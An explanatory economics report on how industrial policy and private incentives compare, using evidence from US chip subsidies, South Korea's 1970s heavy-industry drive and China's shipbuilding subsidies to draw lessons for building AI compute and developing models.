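# Industrial policy and private incentives: lessons from manufacturing for AI compute and model development

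## What are industrial policy and private incentives, and what is AI compute made of?

Industrial policy is government action intended to change what an economy produces, in pursuit of a stated goal. Governments have used it to build up steel, shipbuilding, aircraft and semiconductor industries, and many now want to use it for artificial intelligence (AI), as with Britain's Compute Roadmap, the European Union's AI Factories and South Korea's National Sovereign AI Initiative. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, links such plans to worry about depending on other countries. Much of that worry concerns AI compute, the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models.

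A government can also leave investment to private incentives, meaning the profits, prices and competitive pressures that lead firms to invest without state direction. Private firms own most of today's AI compute. Manufacturing has a much longer record of both approaches, and chipmaking is the closest case because AI runs on chips.

### Industrial policy and private incentives

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) gives the standard recent definition of industrial policies as those that "explicitly target the transformation of the structure of economic activity" for some public goal. The goal is usually innovation or growth, but it can be cleaner energy, jobs in a poor region or a safer supply of some product. The policy must favour some activities over others, so a tax cut only for chip factories counts, but a tax cut for every company does not. The definition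 also covers services and research, so a programme to develop an AI model counts as much as a programme to build a factory.

In practice most cases mix state direction with private incentives. Juhász and colleagues point out that industrial policy always works by giving firms, inventors or investors a reason to move in the direction the government wants. The funding also usually comes from both public and private sources. When the US government began paying companies to build chip plants at home, its awards covered a median of 14.2 per cent of a project's expected capital cost, and at most 38.8 per cent, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Companies had to find the rest themselves, and are unlikely to have done so without expecting a profit.

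Free-market governments also use industrial policy. Margaret Thatcher courted Japanese carmakers with financial incentives, and Augusto Pinochet's Chile subsidised forestry. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the state decides (the industry, the firm, the project, the price) than whether it intervenes. Additionality, the share of supported investment that would not have happened without the support, can be high or low under either a light-touch or a heavy-handed policy.

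### The instruments, from least to most state direction

A general tax credit leaves the most choice to firms. The state sets an activity and a rate, and every company that meets the rules can claim the credit. The US Section 48D credit began at 25 per cent of a firm's qualified investment and is now 35 per cent, according to the legal text in PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §48D*. Regulations from the IRS (2024), the US tax authority, limit it to facilities that make semiconductors or semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Officials do not choose among applicants, but Congress chose the industry and excluded property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026.

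Officials who fund research choose which problems to pay for and usually leave open who will sell the eventual product. The American effort in the space race is the classic large example. Discretionary grants give officials more control, because they choose the projects and bargain over terms. The US Department of Commerce received 103 applications for its chip-plant grants and had funded 40 projects by July 2025, including three by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which won $6.6 billion.

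To make a loan, or to guarantee that the lender will be repaid if the borrower fails, the state must judge whether a business will survive. TSMC's award included $5 billion in loans on top of the grant. The US Department of Energy used guarantees to back the solar-cell maker Solyndra, which failed, and Tesla, which Juhász and colleagues say the support saved from failure.

The state can also act as a customer. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a quantity of output, and a price floor guarantees the producer a minimum price. The US Department of Defense made both promises to MP Materials, an American producer of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* describes a ten-year commitment to take every magnet from a planned factory and a ten-year floor of $110 per kilogram for the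 company's main magnet material. That floor was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark price when the parties signed.

A tariff, which is a tax on imports, raises the price that domestic producers can charge. Ronald Reagan's administration protected American steel, car and motorcycle makers from import competition to encourage them to invest in better technology. Tariffs fit awkwardly into this ranking because the state selects no firm and spends nothing, yet it changes the price for every buyer in the country.

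With an equity stake, the state becomes a part owner, so it gains or loses with the company and may get a say in its decisions. The MP Materials deal also included one. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) reports that the department paid $400 million for 15 per cent of the company, which made the government the largest shareholder. At the far end, the state owns the producer, decides what to build and carries all the risk. South Korea's government founded the steelmaker POSCO in 1968 and finished selling its shares only in 2000.

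Governments spend heavily on several of these at once. *Industrial policy*, from the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries), puts tax concessions for industry at 0.81 per cent of GDP in 2023, grants at 0.74 per cent, and loans, guarantees and public equity at a combined 0.92 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a repaid loan costs the state far less than a grant of the same size.

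### From a chip design to a running model

Frost and colleagues divide the AI industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. A finer division helps here because some steps produce physical goods and others only information.

Chip design comes first. It produces a detailed plan for a circuit, which is information rather than a physical good. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once, or chips built more narrowly for AI, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). American companies lead in design, with Nvidia ahead of AMD, Google and Amazon. Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Nvidia and AMD are "fabless", meaning they own no factories and pay other companies to make their chips.

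Fabrication turns the plan into a physical good. A chip factory, or fab, prints the circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. Leading-edge chips, the kind AI needs, require machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. A new fab costs several billion dollars and takes two to five years to bring into operation, according to GAO. Production is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9 per cent and SMIC of China 5.4 per cent in the same ranking, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高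 市占72.5%稱王*. Those shares cover chips of every kind, and the research group Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced processes alone at about 90 per cent.

AI processors need fast memory beside them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another, and advanced packaging joins those stacks to the processor in a single unit. Three companies account for almost all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea took 50 per cent of revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron of the United States 18 per cent, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK hynix told investors that rivals could not quickly reproduce its production advantages. This argument relies on learning by doing, the fall in unit cost that comes from accumulated experience. But Samsung's share had risen from 21 per cent just one quarter earlier, and the brokerage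 Bernstein has since estimated from Korean export data that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK hynix's $7.6 billion (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

In 2025, memory and packaging limited AI chip production more than processor fabrication did. Epoch AI estimates that the four biggest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging that year, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor output. A country that had acquired only a leading-edge fab would still have had to wait for memory and packaging.

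The finished chips go into data centres, large buildings full of servers that need a lot of cooling and electricity. Unlike chips, data centres cannot be moved. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres around the world), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 per cent of global AI computing power, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone owns about a quarter of the global total, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

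Power also limits AI compute. The AI chips sold by the start of 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI bases its power figures on the chips' ratings, but a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as the chips inside it, so the load would be nearer 20 gigawatts if every chip were installed.

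Training produces a model. A language model contains a vast number of adjustable values, mostly weights, which set how strongly each input affects the output. Developers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens, have it predict the next token, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers. Training uses chip time and electricity but creates no physical product.

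Companies can develop the best AI models without owning the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, get almost all of their compute from hyperscalers and other cloud providers. Epoch AI guesses that these two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when about 16 million were in operation worldwide. Google, by contrast, designs chips, runs data centres and trains its own models.

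Training produces a set of weights, which is a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost. The only earlier part of the chain that can be copied this way is the chip design, and a copied design still needs a fab. Developers therefore have to choose whether to publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private and sell access. Other companies publish theirs, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. American companies lead at the frontier, meaning the highest capability available at the time, while USCC judges that China leads in open models. By the end of 2025, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models published by the Chinese company Alibaba.

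The last step is inference, which means running the trained model for users. The model takes in a question, calculates a likely next token, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Its weights don't change. Inference is a service delivered over a network, and it uses the same sorts of chips and data centres as training. A developer pays to train a model once, however many users it has, but pays for inference with every answer. The hyperscalers and the American AI companies are the big suppliers, but a firm anywhere can offer the service if it has chips and an open-weight model.

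### Building compute and developing models

Few countries have companies at every step of AI production. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) identifies 1,246 companies worth more than $500 million that produce some part of AI, with nearly 700 in the United States and around 250 in China. Most other economies specialise. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan concentrate on computing hardware, and the euro area, Canada and Israel lean towards applications.

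A government outside the two leaders thus has to decide whether to build compute capacity and whether to develop models, two decisions that public debate often treats as one. Compute resembles the older targets of industrial policy. It consists of buildings and machines in a fixed place, officials can count what their money bought, and hospitals or universities can use the capacity as readily as a model developer can. It also depends on parts that a handful of foreign firms make, so money alone may not secure it. A model isn't tied to a location. A country can train one on rented chips abroad, buy access to someone else's, or download an open-weight model for free, and any model it trains itself has to compete with these alternatives from the start.

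Frost and colleagues describe a general trade-off between resilience and duplicating fixed costs that others have already paid. The balance can differ between compute and model development. A country with cheap electricity might do well to attract data centres without ever training a model, while one whose language the big developers serve badly might have reason to fund a model but little reason to own the chips.

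## When do private firms build less than a country needs?

A company builds a plant when it expects the revenue to cover the costs, including the return its investors could earn elsewhere. That calculation leaves out the plant's effects on everyone else, which economists call spillovers. Firms tend to build less than would be best for the country when the spillovers are beneficial, and a subsidy can close the gap. When the spillovers are harmful, as with some of the risks from AI models, firms build too much.

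A country can lack fabs or data centres without a market failure. If a fab would lose money and bring no wider benefit, investors are right not to build it. The case for public money depends on identifying a benefit that investors can't collect.

### Learning that leaks to rivals

Learning by doing makes chips cheaper because engineers find out why some come out faulty and adjust the machines. Economists usually describe this with a learning curve, c(Q) = c1·Q^(-b), where Q is the number of units made so far, c1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the unit cost falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(-b), so if cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, b is about 0.32. Eight times the output is three doublings, which cuts the unit cost to 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of what it was. A newcomer with an eighth of the leader's experience therefore pays nearly twice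 as much per chip, even with the same machines and wages.

That handicap is the basis of the infant-industry argument that governments should protect a new industry until it has learned enough to compete. Alexander Hamilton made the argument in 1791, and Friedrich List took it up in the nineteenth century. But the handicap alone doesn't justify a subsidy. Suppose a new chipmaker would lose $2 billion while it learned and then earn profits worth $3 billion in today's money. Investors who covered the losses would come out $1 billion ahead, so the firm can raise the money privately. If the later profits were worth only $1 billion, nobody should build the plant. The economist Robert Baldwin made this objection in 1969, and Pack and Saggi (2006), in *Is There a Case for Industrial Policy?*, largely defend it. Some reply that investors can't judge a new firm's prospects, but Pack and Saggi answer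 that entrepreneurs routinely overcome this problem. Others reply that investors demand too high a return, but they answer that people who bear a risk ought to be paid for it. They concede that financial markets make large mistakes, such as the tulip and internet-share bubbles, but they think governments should repair the financial system before protecting factories.

Learning inside the firm can cause a different problem, because the company with the most experience has the lowest costs, wins the next order and moves further ahead. *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1988) identifies conditions under which this process ends in monopoly and others under which competition survives. It also argues that a country whose foreign rivals learn much faster may do better to subsidise imports.

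Baldwin's objection no longer holds when other firms can use what one firm learns. If the same chipmaker's engineers move to competitors and its suppliers pass on what they have seen, so that it keeps only $1.5 billion of the $3 billion benefit, it will not invest $2 billion, although the country would gain $1 billion. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, models an extreme case where every domestic firm learns everything the others learn and no learning crosses the border. If the learning phase is short enough for interest to be negligible, the best subsidy per unit equals the gap between today's cost and the mature industry's cost. With a cost of 100 today and 51 at maturity, the subsidy starts at 49 and falls to zero as output accumulates. Even then, a subsidy may not be worth paying. Melitz applies the Mill–Bastable test, which requires that the industry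 eventually survive without help and that the total benefits exceed the total cost of protecting it.

In practice, only part of what a firm learns spreads to other firms, and it also spreads abroad. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that know-how in making memory chips spread as readily between countries as within them. This weakens the case for a national subsidy, because foreign rivals gain some of the know-how that taxpayers funded, and domestic firms can learn from foreign firms for free.

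The form of support matters too. Pack and Saggi argue that a tariff does not stop knowledge from leaking, and that a subsidy to a whole sector is also poorly targeted. The money should go to early entrants that discover something others can use. A flat credit such as Section 48D pays the same rate on an experienced company's fifth fab as on a newcomer's first.

### Investments that pay only if others invest too

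A chip fab needs nearby suppliers of ultra-pure chemicals, and a chemical plant needs a fab to sell to. Suppose each would lose $500 million if built alone and earn $500 million if both were built. Neither company wants to build first, so the country may end up with neither plant even though both would be profitable together. Economists call this a coordination failure.

This coordination problem has a cheap remedy in principle. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government could bring the companies together and ask them to commit at the same time, or guarantee each against loss. If the reasoning is right, both plants make money and the government pays nothing on the guarantee.

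Pack and Saggi doubt that the problem is common. The two companies could sign a long-term contract, or one could buy the other. The fab could also import its chemicals, which the formal models mostly rule out by assuming that suppliers must be local. A multinational big enough to create its own demand for suppliers could solve the problem too. So the argument is strongest for things that are hard to import, such as specialised workers or a power supply. Data centres may face the problem in countries short of grid capacity, because electricity can't be imported by ship.

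Private firms can also build too little because demand is lacking. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided both the Section 48D credit and the chip-plant grants, and the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office ran the grants. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Todd Fisher, the office's founding chief investment officer, says the law gave the office no way to pay for demand. His team had to rely on persuading Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom that helping new American plants was in their own interest.

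### Supply security that no single buyer pays for

A company that switches to a more expensive but safer supplier pays all of the extra cost. Much of the benefit goes to others: workers who keep their jobs in a crisis, customers who still get their goods, armed forces that need the same parts, and competitors that can buy from the new supplier once it exists. Each buyer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

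*Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?* (Scissors, 2025) gives the example of American carmakers, which left themselves dependent on Chinese magnets even though magnets are a tiny share of a vehicle's cost. When China cut off supply, they considered moving production there, which would have deepened the dependence. Not all of this harm is a spillover, though. A carmaker loses heavily when its assembly line stops, so it had a private reason to pay a little more for secure supply. Scissors, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, blames years of private-sector shortsightedness.

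Supply security is also the easiest rationale to abuse, because nearly every industry can claim to be vital. Scissors remarks that companies usually boast of how fast they can add capacity, but say they cannot do it alone when a subsidy is on offer. He gives more weight to goods that a country could not quickly start making in an emergency. Advanced chips fit that description better than older types, which are more widely used but easier to make. Fisher requires that a product be critical, that its supply already be compromised, and that a subsidy be able to change the economics. He thinks leading-edge chips meet all three conditions. The United States made none in 2022, and because fabs are highly automated, most of the American cost disadvantage comes from construction, which a one-off payment can offset.

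Security doesn't require a country to make everything at home. Scissors would drop tariffs to zero for allies that replace Chinese supply, because he expects other foreign producers to do so before American ones do.

### Why governments can do worse

A perfect government could improve matters when a market fails, but Juhász and colleagues use a small model to examine what a real government should do. Without intervention, a market failure of size θ, between 0 and 1, cuts an economy's performance from A to (1 − θ)A. A subsidy s recovers part of the loss but costs φα(s), where φ is higher for less capable governments and α(s) rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows. The best subsidy satisfies θA = φα′(s), where the last increase recovers exactly as much as it costs. The same market failure can therefore justify a generous subsidy in a country with capable officials and almost none in one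 without them.

The most basic difficulty for officials is getting enough information. Pack and Saggi write that officials would need to know, among other things, which firms and industries generate spillovers and which have costs that fall with experience. Some firms learn faster than others, so the right subsidy differs from firm to firm, and officials are unlikely to have the data to set it. They also cannot always rely on results to correct their mistakes. Pack and Saggi describe a model by the economist Klimenko in which a government tries out industries and stops searching once the ones it favours do well enough. The policy then looks successful from outside, even though better industries were never tried.

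Juhász and colleagues reply that governments don't need to pick winners consistently, provided they can drop losers. At Fundación Chile, a Chilean organisation that backs new industries, four successful projects, including one in salmon, reportedly paid for all the others. But dropping losers is also hard. The US government kept supporting Solyndra long after the company had become a lost cause. Fisher, by contrast, warns in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* that officials who avoid every project that could fail will fund only what private investors would have funded anyway.

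Recipients also press for more than they need. In November 2022, before the CHIPS office had awarded anything, SIA (2022), the trade association of American chipmakers, urged it not to reduce grants for firms that would also claim the tax credit. SIA said both were necessary to close a cost gap of 30 to 50 per cent with plants abroad. The makers of leading-edge chips then asked for more than $70 billion in grants and got about $25 billion. Clark, in *The Do's and Don'ts of industrial policy*, warns that politicians may in turn use subsidies to force their own agenda on company managers, and he sees that risk in the US government's 2025 purchase of a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

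Support that should be temporary tends to last because officials and companies come to benefit from continuing a programme, whether or not it still works. Other industries also ask for the same treatment. Scissors accepts that a government can reasonably support four industries on a large scale but thinks that supporting 40 would undermine a market economy. He wants each programme to state at the start whether it will end once it has met its objectives or continue indefinitely. Melitz finds that import quotas, which economists usually dislike, can sometimes work better than subsidies. The best subsidy or tariff shrinks as an industry learns, but someone has to cut it, and interest groups may block the cuts. A fixed import quota protects the industry less as domestic costs fall, without any further decision.

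### Subsidy races

A subsidy that works for one place can fail for a larger area that contains it. When two American states bid for the same factory, the country gets one factory either way, and the winning state's taxpayers pay for the subsidy. Slattery and Zidar (2020) cite an estimate that state and local tax incentives for business have tripled since the 1990s and make up about $46 billion of the $60 billion spent on local economic development.

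Between countries the result depends on the product. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, study goods that become more valuable as more people use them. Buyers ignore the value that their purchase adds for other users, so without intervention they buy too little. The model has two countries with one firm each, and all the buyers live in the importing country. The governments first announce how much of their own firm's research and development (R&D) they will pay for, and the importer also sets a tax on the foreign firm's sales. The firms then choose their output and R&D. The price of good 1 is

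p1 = a + r1 − (1 − b)q1 − m·q2

where a is baseline demand, r1 is the quality gained through R&D, and q1 and q2 are the two firms' sales. The strength of the network effect is b, and m measures how closely the goods compete.

Unless the goods are unrelated (m = 0), a higher subsidy in the importing country raises the exporting country's best subsidy, which is how a subsidy race starts. Who gains from the race depends on the strength of the network effect (b) and how the goods are related (m). With a weak network effect and goods that compete moderately (m = 0.25), the exporting country loses more than the importing country gains, so the world is worse off. A stronger network effect can make the world better off, but the exporter still loses at m = 0.25. Both countries gain only when the network effect is strong and the goods barely compete, or when the goods complement each other. If the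 goods compete at all, both gain only if the importer subsidises imports rather than taxing them. The importing country does not lose in any of these numerical examples.

Hashimzade and Sun's numbers are illustrative, and they assume governments maximise national welfare and face no lobbying. Still, their conditions for mutual gain don't favour fabs, because contract chipmakers compete closely for the same orders. The area of mutual gain is also smaller for R&D that lowers production costs than for R&D that improves the product. They give factory automation and better manufacturing yields as examples of R&D that lowers costs.

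A country that does not subsidise its industries may lose welfare when others subsidise theirs. *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policies in the Global Economy* (2024) estimates that if only the United States and China subsidise, American welfare rises by 1.28 per cent and Chinese welfare by 3.31 per cent, while the European Union, Japan and India each lose between 0.5 and 0.61 per cent. If every economy subsidises, all of them gain, including the EU by 1.03 per cent and Japan by 1.14 per cent. These gains depend heavily on governments subsidising some industries more than others. If each government must subsidise all manufacturers at the same rate, Japan's gain falls to 0.30 per cent and the EU's to 0.53 per cent.

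### What an extra dollar of investment costs

A government pays for all the investment it supports but gains only the part that firms would not have made anyway, so each additional dollar of investment costs more when that part is smaller.

Take a tax credit at rate s that raises an industry's investment from I0 to I1. The state pays s on the whole of I1, and the extra investment is I1 − I0, so

cost per extra dollar = s·I1 / (I1 − I0) = s / (1 − I0/I1)

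If a 35 per cent credit lifts investment from 100 to 120, the state pays 42 for 20 of new investment, or 2.1 dollars for each extra dollar. The credit would have to lift investment from 100 to about 154 to bring that cost down to one dollar.

If a grant covers a share s of a project's cost, and p is the probability that the firm would not have built the plant without it, each dollar of project cost uses s dollars of public money and brings an average of p dollars of extra investment. The public cost per dollar of extra investment is therefore s/p. A grant of 14 per cent, about the median that GAO reported for American chip plants, costs $0.28 per extra dollar if p is 0.5.

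The two formulas are the same because 1 − I0/I1 is the share of credit-supported investment that is additional. In the credit example, that share is one-sixth.

| Share of supported investment that is additional | Cost per extra dollar, 35% credit | Cost per extra dollar, 14% grant |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.35 | $0.14 |
| 50% | $0.70 | $0.28 |
| 25% | $1.40 | $0.56 |
| 17% (one-sixth) | $2.10 | $0.84 |
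| 2% | $17.50 | $7.00 |

The grant looks far cheaper than the credit, but much of that advantage depends on what officials know. A smaller payment normally changes fewer decisions. Suppose the response is proportional to the subsidy rate, and officials hand out 14 per cent grants at random. If a 35 per cent credit is decisive for one dollar of investment in six, the grants would be decisive for about one in 15. Each extra dollar of investment would then cost the government about $2.10 (0.14 divided by one-fifteenth), the same as with the credit. Under that assumption, the grant is cheaper only if officials can tell which projects need it.

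Some evidence supports critics of subsidies. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages*, reviewed 34 estimates and concluded that typical American state and local incentives change the decisions of 2 to 25 per cent of the firms that receive them, though he thinks many studies overstate the effect. At rates of 2 to 25 per cent, a 14 per cent grant would cost between 0.56 and 7 dollars per extra dollar of investment. But local incentives mostly influence where in the country a firm goes, so they are an imperfect guide to a national programme that competes with Taiwan or Singapore.

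The CHIPS office aimed to give each project the minimum federal funding that would achieve the programme's goals, a rule set out in CHIPS for America's *Catalyzing Private Investment* (2023). Officials estimated the return a project would earn, compared it with the firm's hurdle rate (the lowest return the firm would accept), and worked out how much public money would close the gap. Mike Schmidt, the office's director, calls this "as much art as science". The estimates depend on forecasts about the applicant's own business, and an applicant gains by making its project look marginal. But these firms had real alternatives. TSMC could have built in Taiwan, and Micron already had fabs in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

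Bargaining could also raise p directly. If a company was already building one fab, the office would fund a small part of it in return for commitments to build a second and a third. The formula for a grant alone understates the cost of such deals, though, because most recipients could also claim the tax credit. A 14 per cent grant plus the original 25 per cent credit is a 39 per cent subsidy, which costs 0.78 per extra dollar at p = 0.5.

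Nobody observes I0, so every estimate has to guess what would have happened without the policy. Clark projected the industry's spending from the trend before Congress took up the CHIPS Act. He found that companies had announced about $300 billion more American investment than the trend implied, but he expected only about $120 billion of it to appear between 2023 and 2026. A trend from before 2022 can't account for the AI boom that followed, so the boom, rather than the law, may explain part of that $120 billion. Schmidt thinks the boom made a worldwide surge in fab building inevitable, and that the law's role was to bring a good share of it to the United States. On that view, most of the extra American investment would otherwise have gone to other countries.

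A cost above one dollar isn't automatically waste, because money paid to a firm's domestic owners stays in the country. The national loss is the damage done by the taxes that raised the money, plus whatever goes to foreign shareholders. The country has to weigh that loss against the spillovers from the extra plant, which are harder to measure than the subsidy.

### Choosing between tax credits and grants

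Tax credits are quicker than grants because nobody has to approve them, while grants need applications, reviews and contracts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Implementing Industrial Policy* (2024) notes that almost two years after the CHIPS Act passed, the government had formally awarded less than $1 billion of its $52 billion. The clean-energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, also passed in 2022, reached companies much sooner. But most had no cap, and the estimated cost of that law rose from $369 billion to about $820 billion. Tax confidentiality also hides who receives the money, so outsiders can't easily check what it bought. According to the Tax Policy Center, the tax authority has little capacity to audit the claims.

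Schmidt and Fisher, the two officials who ran the chip grants, both prefer tax credits but differ in emphasis. Schmidt would make simple credits the default and require a special justification for giving officials discretion, because discretion invites political abuse. Fisher stresses how much credits fail to achieve, since a company claiming one will do what it had planned. With grants, his team could ask for another fab, or for the advanced packaging plants that nobody had offered to build in the programme's first year.

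Chips suited that kind of bargaining unusually well. Only five companies can make leading-edge chips, so an office that peaked at 180 people could study each one closely. In an industry with thousands of small producers, officials would have far less chance to learn which of them needed the money.

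## What did state-directed manufacturing achieve outside the chip industry?

Economists can estimate what firms would have built without a programme by tracking industries or towns that the government passed over, or by running a mathematical model of the industry without the subsidies. Recent studies have used these methods on South Korea's heavy industry, China's shipyards and the factories the US government built during the Second World War.

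### South Korea's heavy industry drive

In 1969 President Richard Nixon declared that the United States would no longer give direct military support to its Asian allies. South Korea had no arms industry and feared an invasion from the North. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee's government launched a drive to build the industries needed to produce weapons: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

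The government relied mainly on cheap credit. Subsidised loans, not all of them for heavy industry, made up half of domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points less than those on ordinary loans. Firms in the chosen sectors could also pick one of several tax breaks, such as a five-year tax holiday or an 8 per cent credit on machinery, and they paid less duty on imported inputs. Park's successors dismantled these incentives after his assassination in 1979.

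Foreign lenders had considered these industries a poor investment. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked an early steel mill, and the World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Their refusal suggests that heavy industry would have grown more slowly without the state, but it doesn't show how much more slowly.

Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, estimates the gap with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that received a policy with the change over the same years in a group that did not:

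effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (others after − others before)

Lane applies this to the logarithm of output, so the subtraction compares growth rates. If output tripled in the targeted industries and doubled in the others, the estimated effect would be a 50 per cent increase in output (3/2 = 1.5). The subtraction removes the effect of anything that lifted all Korean manufacturing equally, such as a better-educated workforce, but not the effect of other events that touched only heavy industry after 1973. The method therefore assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the drive. Nobody can test that directly, but Lane shows that their output moved together from 1967 to 1972.

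One dataset covers 278 narrowly defined industries, about 100 of them targeted. After 1972, output in the targeted industries was on average 128 per cent higher than it would have been if they had grown like the rest. Value added per worker was 17 per cent higher, employment 64 per cent higher and prices nearly 10 per cent lower. A second dataset, which covers 88 broader industries and more years before the drive, implies a smaller output effect of about 77 per cent.

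The output gap was still there in 1986, when the data end. Export gains came more slowly. Targeted products became about 10 percentage points more likely to show a comparative advantage, which by the usual measure means that a product makes up a larger share of a country's exports than of world exports. These gains were largest in the 1980s, after the support had stopped, so an evaluation in 1979 would have missed much of the benefit.

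Heavy industry might have been growing everywhere in those years, so Lane repeated the comparison in other countries and subtracted their results from Korea's. Korea's targeted products were still 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage than the same products in countries at a similar level of development.

The drive also affected the industries it did not target, which form the comparison group. The gap between the two groups would overstate the benefit if the state had cut off credit to light industry, but Lane finds that investment in the non-targeted industries kept rising. Those that bought more from the targeted sectors also grew faster, by about 4.4 per cent for each percentage point of their output's value spent on targeted goods. Industries that sold to the targeted sectors gained little. Since some of the comparison group benefited, the simple estimate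 may be slightly too low.

The productivity evidence is weaker. Total factor productivity measures how much a plant produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In the 1980s it was between zero and 6 per cent higher in the targeted plants, and Lane found no clear difference with two of his five ways of calculating it. Much of the extra output seems to have come from extra machines, materials and workers, which could have been used elsewhere. Lane does not estimate what the drive cost or how it affected the economy as a whole, so his results don't establish whether it was worth the money.

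### China's shipyards

China later chose one of the same industries, shipbuilding. At the turn of the century it built less than 10 per cent of the world's ships. The national plan for 2006 to 2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the government set output goals of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. Chinese yards met both goals several years early.

China didn't publish what it spent on shipbuilding, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) inferred it in *Industrial Policy Implementation*. Using data for 1998 to 2014 on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, they estimated what it cost each yard to build ships, given its size, location, order book and the price of steel. They counted any fall in Chinese costs from 2006 that these factors couldn't explain as a subsidy. By this method, production subsidies were worth 14 to 18 per cent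 of the price of a ship between 2006 and 2008. Its weakness is that it also counts anything else that lowered Chinese yards' costs at that time as a subsidy. The estimate was somewhat larger when they pooled the three countries and used difference-in-differences, with Japanese and Korean yards as the comparison group.

They then simulated the world shipbuilding industry with and without the policy. From 2006 to 2013, the subsidies came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), against industry revenue of about 1,360 billion yuan. Chinese yards invested 80 billion yuan, compared with 33 billion without the policy, and 143 new yards opened instead of 64. China's world market share was 42 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

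China's shipbuilding subsidies succeeded by the test of additionality. Without them, about 59 per cent of the investment would not have happened and 55 per cent of the new yards would not have opened. But each yuan the state spent raised Chinese yards' lifetime profits by only 0.18 yuan. Including the benefit to Chinese shipowners from cheaper ships brings the total gain to 0.24 yuan. Neither figure includes the economic cost of raising the money through taxes.

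Only 30 per cent of China's extra ship production added to world supply, and the rest replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. Those yards lost 144 billion yuan in profits, nearly as much as Chinese yards gained before subtracting investment and entry costs. The extra ships also lowered prices, by about 17 per cent for bulk carriers after 2009. Shipowners around the world, few of them Chinese, gained 290 billion yuan from the lower prices.

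Some instruments wasted much less than others:

| Subsidy | What it covered | Estimated cost, 2006–2013 | Lifetime profit gained per yuan, if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster depreciation | 37 billion yuan | 0.74 |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to ship buyers | 156 billion yuan | 0.50 |
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, quicker licences | 431 billion yuan | 0.32 |
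| All three together | | 624 billion yuan | 0.18 |

China spent more on entry subsidies for shipyards than on any other kind, though they were the least effective. They drew in small, high-cost yards, while investment and production subsidies mostly helped large yards that already had low costs. Together, the subsidies returned less than any one of them would have alone, because each kept open yards that the others had attracted. Shipyards also have to pay for land, managers and maintenance when they have no orders, as many did after the 2008 financial crisis. Without the subsidies, Chinese yards would have made 19 per cent fuller use of their capital during that slump.

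Every instrument cost more than it added in profit, but investment and production subsidies each raised industry revenue by about 1.5 yuan per yuan spent. That may explain why Chinese officials like these subsidies, because officials' promotions often depend on output and revenue targets.

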